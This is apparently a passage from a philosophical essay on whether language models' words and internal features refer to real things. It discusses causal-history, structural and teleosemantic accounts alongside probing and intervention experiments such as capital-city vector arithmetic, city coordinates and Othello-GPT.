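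Inheriting grammar from the training text isn't always enough to give a model's new sentences meaning, since some grammatical sentences make no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model's output must also inherit the text's intelligibility. Their rough test is whether a model reliably produces intelligible text after learning from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. Modern language models seem to pass. If so, their new sentences can have derivative meaning, with both the words and the coherence coming from the people who wrote the training text.

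This explanation has trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about the person using that name. GPT-4 described a "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so GPT-4 had no earlier use to inherit.

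They consider whether human intentions could enter somewhere else and find each suggestion wanting.

- The people who rate a model's answers can't be essential, because models without this training could probably perform the task too.
- Developers might have built the same model for a different purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are.
- A random process might have generated the prompt by chance.
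- Readers can also find meaning in words that the wind has drawn in sand.

They conclude that such cases are some evidence that models themselves have intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if those states explain its behaviour well.

Less dramatically, if "Committee of Public Safety" has derivative reference, a description that uses it might supply a referent for "Marion Starlight", as a description did for Lewis's "Jack the Ripper". But most of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. The reason to favour Robespierre would be that GPT-4 had drawn on its vectors for "Robespierre" when it produced the text. The reference of the model's words would then depend partly on what those internal features are about.

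### From words to features

A system can produce words that refer to something without having an internal state that represents it. A photocopier can print "Shakespeare" without any internal state that represents Shakespeare, and so can Lederman and Mahowald's random-word program. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only about a model's words and set aside whether the model itself refers. So even if "Aberdeen" in a model's answer refers to the city, the direction from which a probe reads the city's latitude might not be about anything.

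Even if the vectors belong to the causal chain because it runs through them to the output, that isn't enough to fix what they refer to. The vector for the token "Paris" exists because people wrote "Paris", and they wrote it because of the city, but this is already true before training begins. Developers start by giving each token a vector of random numbers, and a look-up table connects that vector with the word. If the chain were enough, the random vector would refer to Paris as well as the trained one does, and the map that Gurnee and Tegmark found would play no part in the reference. The latitude direction is even harder to place on a chain of naming, because it isn't a copy of any word and it developed from sentences about thousands of places.

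Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states, as well as its outputs, can be about things in the world. Models have no direct causal contact with those things, but the people who wrote the training text did, and what they wrote carries information about those things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. People acquire representations of democracy and universities in a similar way, through social learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain of testimony. On their view, the model's states can be about uranium even if nobody interprets them, although this connection depends on people.

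The comparison shows that indirect contact doesn't prevent representation, but not that the model's states are enough like human thoughts for testimony to work the same way. A person who learns about uranium already has thoughts about metals, rocks and danger, many of which began with things she saw or touched. Testimony adds to those thoughts, whereas a text-only model has to get everything from testimony.

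### Talk about absent things

Williams points out that people often write about what isn't there, which poses a challenge to the informational part of this argument. If one of Bender and Koller's islanders mentioned coconuts most often when she had run out of them, her use of the word would be evidence that there were none on the beach.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that text carries information about more than the writer's surroundings. A reader can learn something about coconuts from "Coconuts grow on palms", however far the writer is from one. If coconuts grew underground, or the year had ten months, the text and the vectors would be different. This seems a good answer for facts that many people have checked and described. It is weaker where most writers are mistaken or are making things up, because the text would be much the same whatever the facts were.

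Kripke's account, which traces a name's reference through the history of its use, handles error better. Luke's sentence gives no reliable information about Peano, but it still connects his use of the name with Peano. A model could likewise produce a name that refers to someone even if its training text was wrong about that person on every point.

Some causal chains do not lead back to an object. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must be, and observers found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers searched for it, but it doesn't exist. A language model fitted to the astronomy books of 1860 might well have placed "Neptune" and "Vulcan" close together among the planets. The arrangement of the vectors need not show that "Neptune" traces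 back to a planet and "Vulcan" only to a mistaken hypothesis.

### Where does the chain end?

The vector for "Paris" has many causes, including the city, what people believe about it, the sentences they wrote and the files that developers collected. We therefore can't tell which of these the vector represents just by pointing to a causal chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that causal links alone are too common to make something a representation, since every effect carries information about its cause.

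The people who use the word "Paris" have settled that it refers to the city. They use it to book trains there and to correct each other about where it is, and they have other expressions for people's beliefs about Paris and for the word itself. A copy of the word inherits its reference, which is why the photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the playwright rather than to the biographer's opinion of him or to the page that was copied.

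Nobody has used a vector in this way, so it could stand for the city, for what people think of the city, or for the word "Paris", which the network has to predict. The photocopied seating plan raised the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière add the condition that training must have given the state the function of carrying information about the thing it represents. This condition needs a separate argument.

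### If history does the work, what is left for structure?

One answer is that causal links fix what is represented and structure contributes nothing. Luke's beliefs about Peano are wrong and a photocopier has no beliefs, yet both produce words that refer. Newman's result does not threaten this answer, because the answer does not depend on a match between structures. The ring of months and the map of cities would then be facts about how models store text, with no bearing on what anything in them represents.

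Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that a purely historical account is too permissive. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be connected to its training text as firmly as the best model. He also imagines two models trained on a sentence saying that Benny slams the door. One predicts "door" because it associates doors with slamming, and the other because it associates them with Benny. Their causal links to the text are equally good, but the first seems to understand the sentence better.

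Søgaard makes a related argument against the view that only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer. Suppose that this last stage of training happens to change none of a model's weights. The models before and after it are then identical, yet on this view only one of them understands language, which Søgaard finds absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. They consider an untrained model whose random weights happen to equal those of a trained one, and hold that its states would represent nothing until it began to acquire a history of its own.

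These cases count more heavily against a historical account of understanding than against one of reference. We expect understanding to show in what a system can do, so it is odd to grant it to one of two identical systems and deny it to the other. Reference, however, can differ between such systems. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth say and infer the same things but refer to different liquids. Reference also requires little understanding, since Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

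A second answer is that meaning comes mostly from structure, and reference is an extra. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, or how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", though neither has an obvious referent. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or a scent that intelligent ants used as a stamp, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. Language models have learned many of these relations between concepts, so on this view they already have an important part of meaning.

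Newman's result doesn't threaten the claim that meaning of this kind consists in relations among concepts, because that claim doesn't require the relations to single out anything in the world. But Piantadosi and Hill also write that having the right relationships "allows you to determine the reference", and this is exposed to the objection. One of their own examples shows why. They note that physicists understand force, mass and acceleration partly through the equation

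*F* = *m* × *a*.

The equation *F* = *m* × *a* alone can't show that "force" means force, because voltage equals current times resistance, which has the same form. It also can't distinguish mass from acceleration, because *m* × *a* equals *a* × *m*. More physics would rule out these alternatives, but not the copies supplied by Newman's construction, which can copy the whole of physics at once.

Piantadosi and Hill can reply that conceptual role may include more than links between concepts. They count reference as one optional part of it and think perception and action would enrich what models mean. If a role includes using "coconut" to pick out coconuts on a beach, it may well determine what the word refers to, but a text-only model can't use the word that way.

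According to the third answer, history fixes which thing a model represents, and structure fixes how the model represents it. For example, the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, but people once thought of them as two different things. Rhee develops a view of this kind for language models. He accepts that historical chains can connect a word with a thing, but points out that a chain doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. To tell them apart, the model needs what he calls a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences and uses that training turns into numerical relations.

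Fixing the target by causal history has an advantage over relying on resemblance alone, because it allows a model's structure to be wrong about its target. A map labeled "Aberdeen" is a bad map of Aberdeen if its streets are in the wrong places, even if they fit some other town perfectly. Similarly, a model that put Edinburgh east of Bristol would be mistaken about Edinburgh.

But a map also needs a key to show what its lines stand for. Suppose a map has dots labelled Aberdeen, Leeds and Dover, with lines joining some of them. The labels identify the towns, but without a key the lines might stand for railways, family visits or shipments of fish. Newman's construction guarantees that some relation among those three towns matches the lines. The third answer therefore avoids Newman's objection only if something fixes the relations as well as the things.

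Søgaard thinks that language models already meet this condition. He argues that a match with their vectors isn't trivial, because the measure of similarity between vectors is fixed in advance, and that Newman's objection doesn't apply to a network of interpretable relations. He assigns the roles differently, suggesting that structure fixes what colour words refer to and chains of communication fix what names refer to. However, a fixed measure on the vectors settles only one side of the match. The physicist in Newman's argument also had a definite diagram, but she couldn't say which relation in the world it described. Calling a relation among vectors interpretable means that someone can match it with, for example, distance or time, and in the experiments with probes, researchers supplied that match.

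The words "north" and "east" in the training text have histories that connect them to directions on the ground. But a direction in activation space is not a copy of either word. If anything in a model serves as a key, it is presumably the way later layers use that direction when the model is asked which of two towns is farther north.

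## Does the way a model uses its structure pick out one target?

If a map has no key, the way people use it can settle what its lines stand for. If drivers reach the towns by following the lines, and get lost wherever the lines depart from the roads, it is reasonable to say that the lines stand for roads. The lines may also match the railways, but that match doesn't help the drivers reach the towns. The philosopher Nicholas Shea bases his account of representation on this idea. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he argues that an isomorphism can help to fix content only if a system exploits it, and that systems often don't rely on even a clear isomorphism. Shea developed the account in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, and Williams applies it to language models.

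### A rat's map

Shea's main example is the place cells of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps mammals find their way. Each place cell fires most when the animal is in a particular place. In rats, cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another, so they tend to fire together. This pattern of firing resembles the layout of the places, although the cells aren't arranged like a map in the brain. In several models of route-planning, the rat relies on this resemblance before it sets off. The network of place cells runs "offline", without following the rat's actual position, and the rat uses the links between cells to find the shortest route to the food.

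An exploited resemblance has to meet two conditions:

- The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. In the rat, the links between place cells affect which route it takes.
- The system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the target. If the links stopped matching the tunnels of the burrow, the rat would make long detours or miss the food.

Shea illustrates the first condition by imagining that neurons differ slightly in colour. Somebody could perhaps pair a person's neurons with things around her so that the neurons' differences in shade match some relation among those things. But no process in the brain responds to these differences, so the resemblance gives the neurons no content. Inside a system, the first condition rules out almost all the relations that Newman's construction allows, leaving only the few that affect what the system does next.

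The first condition doesn't limit the target, since we can still copy the rat's pattern of firing onto any collection of the right size. In Williams's example, a frog's neural distances happen to match the distances among some asteroids. The frog meets the first condition if its brain responds to those neural distances. The second condition excludes the asteroids, because their arrangement doesn't help to explain how the frog gets its food.

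The second condition needs some care. Suppose we copy the rat's map onto a group of asteroids and write down the result as a fixed list of pairs. If we scramble the rat's map, it will match both the burrow and the asteroids less well, and the rat will find less food. As long as we change only the map, the rat's success seems to depend on both matches equally. To find out which match matters, we have to change the targets. The rat may go wrong if someone blocks a tunnel, but not if someone moves an asteroid. Researchers can easily change a language model's activations, but they can seldom change the world while keeping everything else the same.

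### Adding a vector for "capital of"

Each step in a language model adds something to a token's vector instead of replacing it. If the vector before a step is *x* and the step adds *o*, the result is *x* + *o*. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used this fact to follow a small model, GPT2-Medium, as it worked out the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the vector into word probabilities, as if the model had already finished. At layer 18, the most probable word was "Poland". Layer 19 then added a vector *o*, and the most probable word became "Warsaw":

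vector for "Poland" + *o* → "Warsaw".

They then put the same *o* into runs that had nothing to do with capitals. One prompt repeated the nonsense phrase "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China", which the model would normally have produced. When the researchers substituted *o* for part of what layers 18 to 23 would have added, the most probable next word was "Beijing".

The results were more mixed across the full dataset of 248 countries and territories. On average, the intervention raised the right capital from about 10th place to about 3rd, and it ranked the capital first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases, the intervention had no real effect. Usually the country's own name stayed on top, but sometimes an unrelated city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had learned only weak associations between rarely mentioned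 countries and their capitals. The same procedure helped less with capitals in GPT-J, a larger model.

Even so, this is good evidence that a relation among the vectors affects the model's processing. The network itself adds *o* when it answers the question, so the relation "differs by *o*" is not one that someone constructed to fit a list of capitals. Williams speculates that the model may compute the step from "France" to "Paris" and then take the same step from "Poland". He warns against generalising from this case. A model might use one particular step between vectors without being sensitive to distances in its activation space, so researchers have to test each relation separately.

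The experiment gives little evidence about the second condition. The vector *o* could lead from a country to its capital, or from a country's name to the name that people usually write after "the capital of". Merullo and colleagues found that the model uses such steps to recall things from its training, and hardly at all when the answer is already in the prompt. But what it recalls could be either a fact or a habit of writing. The failures for rarely mentioned countries don't help decide between the two, since a model that learns from text would learn little about those countries in either case.

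### Pushing cities off the map

Williams also discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) that did change how well a model's vectors matched the world. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When a prompt mentioned a city such as Tokyo, they pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probe associated with the city's true position. They then asked the model to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

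Pushing the activations away from the true position made the models much worse at naming the country. Pushing them towards it helped only a little, though more than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the models were already close to the best they could do.

Williams has reservations because Chen and colleagues changed only the match with real geography, which leaves open whether changing the match with word statistics would have mattered more. Williams also questions scoring the answers by whether they were true, since both models had learned only to predict text. Another problem is that a city's position is a good guide to its country, so the direction that a probe reads as longitude may also help the model separate Japan from France. Disturbing that direction could spoil the answer even if the model doesn't use map positions. Asking which of two cities lies farther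 west would be a more direct test.

### Flipping a disc in Othello

The clearest case of a network exploiting a resemblance comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs and turning over the opponent's discs that they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in its activation space that show whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player about to move, or holds one of the opponent's.

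They then changed a single square in the activations from "yours" to "mine". Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because many kinds of damage would make a network less accurate, but hardly any would make it predict moves that would be legal if that disc belonged to the other player. The network's predictions depend on its internal board, and their accuracy depends on how well that board matches the position in the game.

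Millière and Buckner call this perhaps the most compelling evidence that language models could, in principle, have a simple kind of world model. They add that later research suggests Othello-GPT works out the position by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by one consistent method. There is also no evidence that it uses its internal board to plan several moves ahead. They consider it more controversial whether ordinary language models exploit resemblances to the real world.

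Othello is also unusual in how closely the text and its subject are connected. The list of moves and the rules together determine where every disc is, even if someone wrote out the game without a board. So the position is as much a fact about the list of moves as about any discs on a table. Othello-GPT shows that a network can discover and use a structure that nobody wrote down in its training text, but not that a network can represent something the text leaves open, such as whether the writers of sentences about Poland are right.

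### What counts as success?

Exploited resemblance depends on success, and whether a language model succeeds depends on how we describe its task. When a model answers "Warsaw", it may be naming the capital of Poland or predicting the word that people would write. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków without people knowing, the same answer would fail at the first task and succeed at the second. Williams argues that we need some reason to prefer one description, or different people will reach different verdicts when they apply the second condition.

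Shea answers by looking at what kept the behaviour going in the past, which could be natural selection, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, and they have kept this habit because most of those things were flies, which frogs can eat. A frog that catches a dark speck that isn't food has therefore failed, even though it has done what frogs normally do.

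The nearest equivalent for a language model is training. In pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, the penalty for each token is

−log P(the token that actually came next).

A model's penalty in training is smaller when it gave a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. If a training sentence names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model gets a smaller penalty for expecting "Sydney" than for expecting "Canberra", because the penalty does not depend on whether the sentence is true. Williams concludes that a model with only this training succeeds when it produces probable text.

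When developers train a chatbot further on human preferences, they often guide the training with scores from a separate network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Raters can reject an answer because it is false, even if it is very probable as text. Williams therefore thinks a model trained this way can have the task of giving appropriate answers, which include true ones.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant looks instead to the people who make and use a model. He argues that norms of appropriate use determine what it represents, and that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. On his view, an individual user can't change what a model represents, just as a map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone misuses it to get around Brussels. Shea's account also allows for misuse, because it depends on the history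 that kept a behaviour going rather than on a single occasion. But Ruyant's answer is about what the whole model represents for the people who use it, so it could be correct even if a feature inside the model represents Lisbon.

### Does training on preferences connect features with facts?

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token. They argue that its internal states can acquire further functions that involve the world, most clearly through training on human preferences.

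They imagine that judges see pairs of answers and always choose the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that carry information about the relevant facts help to produce the chosen answers, so training keeps or strengthens those states because they carry that information. These states then have the function of tracking the facts. If the model gives a false answer, some of its states may have failed to do what training selected them for, and a representation must be capable of this kind of error.

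The argument is strongest where the judges check answers against a reliable source, because the facts then help explain why training kept the states behind those answers. It is weaker where the judges share a mistake, because training would reinforce it. Real raters also care about things besides accuracy, such as whether an answer is helpful or harmful. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that these standards involve the world too, since an answer helps only if it works. That seems right, but a standard such as helpfulness does much less to settle what any particular feature represents.

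Raters also see only a small sample of a model's possible answers, but the structure of the model's features might give those features content beyond that sample. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, discusses honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to nectar. The angle between the dance and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, but such a dance would still have a definite meaning, because it falls under the same rule as the others. Similarly, suppose that training on preferences selected a model's latitude direction because it helped with questions about a few hundred cities. The values along that direction for cities that no rater ever asked about might then have content too.

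Coelho Mollo and Millière also answer an objection from Grindrod, who finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could make the difference between a model that represents things and one that doesn't, since models are already impressive before this stage of training. They reply that being impressive and having content are separate. Many simple organisms have internal states that represent something, while a system could produce remarkable results without any such states. A small amount of training can therefore matter a great deal if it introduces a new standard of correctness.

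The reply meets the objection as Grindrod states it. A related worry is that the latitude direction probably exists before anyone rates the model's answers, and the later training may leave it unchanged. Shea's account can allow for this, because an outcome can count as a success if it helped to reinforce an existing behaviour. A feature might then acquire a new function without changing, as long as it helped to earn the rewards that kept it in place. But researchers would have to show this for the feature in question, and not just that the chatbot went through such training, since the raters may never have rewarded anything that depended on latitude.

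### Does predicting text require a model of the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument, which they admit is more controversial, is that pre-training alone can sometimes give features world-involving functions. People can describe the same state of affairs in many ways. If a text states the capital of each of 50 countries in 100 phrasings, a model could memorise 5,000 sentences, or it could store 50 pairs and 100 patterns, only 150 items. The more ways there are to say the same thing, the more a network saves by storing what the sentences have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training therefore favours internal states that track the hidden causes of the text, as Othello-GPT's states track the board.

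They expect this to happen only in limited areas, because most writing doesn't follow strict rules like those of a game. Even within those areas, the argument doesn't show whether a network would store pairs of countries and cities or pairs of words that go together. It gives a good reason to expect the network to store 50 pairs instead of 5,000 sentences, but either kind of pair would save the same amount of storage.

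Williams is more cautious for this reason. He accepts that a model could represent the true capitals as a step towards predicting text. If a story calls for a line from someone who is bad at geography, the model might start with the true capital and then adjust its answer away from it, using a representation of the facts to predict a falsehood. But it could equally go straight from one class of words to another. We know that training rewarded probable text, but not how the model produces it, so Williams proposes an experiment to find out.

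### Williams's test

The experiment needs cases where the facts and the word statistics differ, such as Williams's examples of Australia and Nigeria.

| Country | Capital | City that probably occurs with it most often |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos |
| Poland | Warsaw | Warsaw |

Researchers would first choose a layer and measure how well the relations among its vectors fit each list of cities. They would then alter the layer in two ways. One change would strengthen the links between "Australia" and "Canberra" and between "Nigeria" and "Abuja". The other would strengthen the countries' links with "Sydney" and "Lagos" by the same amount. Poland provides no evidence, because both lists give the same city for it.

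After each change, Williams would measure the model's performance in many contexts. For a model with only pre-training, he would measure the probability it gives to the words people actually write. For a model also trained on human preferences, he would measure whether its answers are true and appropriate. If the model relies on one of the two matches, improving that match should help performance more than improving the other, and spoiling it should hurt performance more.

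| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A better fit to the capitals helps more | The layer relies on its match with the capitals, and simple co-occurrence doesn't explain its success |
| A better fit to co-occurrence helps more | The layer relies on word statistics, and its match with the capitals is a by-product |
| Each helps in different contexts | The model uses both structures, perhaps for different tasks |
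| Neither makes much difference | The model doesn't rely on this layer's structure, or relies on some other relation |

The first result would go well beyond what Merullo and Chen and their colleagues found, because it would compare two candidates directly. But the way researchers score the answers could produce it too easily. Suppose a late layer feeds almost directly into the model's output. Moving "Australia" closer to "Canberra" in that layer would make the model answer "Canberra" and raise its score for truth. This could happen even in a model that had relied entirely on word statistics until the researchers supplied the right answer.

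Researchers could reduce this risk by asking the model questions other than the one they had just answered for it. After strengthening the link between "Australia" and "Canberra", they could ask where the national parliament sits or where most embassies are. If the model now answered correctly where it had been wrong before, the altered relation would be doing more than supplying a word. Flipping one disc in Othello-GPT was convincing for a similar reason, because it affected which of several other moves were legal.

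Researchers can also begin with a model's mistakes. Millière and Buckner describe a test for a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether the model's activations have the value that normally goes with a plural subject, then shift them to the singular value. If the verb becomes singular too, the wrong value probably caused the mistake. The same test could work on a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia. But Millière and Buckner stress that the test needs an outside standard of correctness. A vector that links Australia with Sydney is wrong about the capital but may be right about which words occur together, and correcting it doesn't show which of these it was supposed to track.

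### When the world and the description always agree

Simple co-occurrence is also a weak rival, since a language model can learn what usually follows a phrase such as "the capital of Australia is". If we replace the last column of the table of cities with the name that usually follows this phrase for each country, the new column will probably match the capitals in all three rows. Any change to the layer that improved its fit to one column would then improve its fit to the other. Williams acknowledges that his test works only if the two structures differ somewhere. The more accurate people's descriptions are, the fewer differences researchers will find.

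When two possible targets agree everywhere, performance can't separate them, but the history of the behaviour sometimes can. Suppose that every small dark thing that ever flew past a frog was edible, so that "small dark thing" and "food" always picked out the same objects. Shea would still say that the frog's task is to catch food, because frogs that caught dark specks with no food in them would have starved. In effect, we ask which of the two properties, if it alone had been different, would have changed what kept the behaviour going.

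Pre-training would have reinforced "Warsaw" even if the capital of Poland had been Kraków, as long as everyone still wrote "Warsaw", and it would have reinforced "Kraków" if everyone had written that while the capital was Warsaw. In both cases, what gets reinforced depends on what people write rather than on which city is the capital. This counts in favour of text as the target, even if the text has never been wrong.

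Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that this argument considers only the nearest cause. People write "Warsaw" in many different sentences because Warsaw is the capital, so a state that tracks the common source of those sentences tracks a fact about Poland. They could add that the frog's eye receives only patterns of light, yet nobody concludes that the frog is hunting them. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because food affects the frog's survival whatever the light is like, whereas the location of Poland's capital affects pre-training only through what people write about it.

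Training on preferences gives a different result, at least where raters check the facts. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, raters would keep rewarding "Warsaw" until their sources were updated and then reward "Kraków", even if most of the original training data still had "Warsaw". A change in the facts can therefore affect this kind of training in a way that it can't affect training on a fixed collection of text. That is a reason to take the world as the target, but only for features that helped to produce answers the raters could check.
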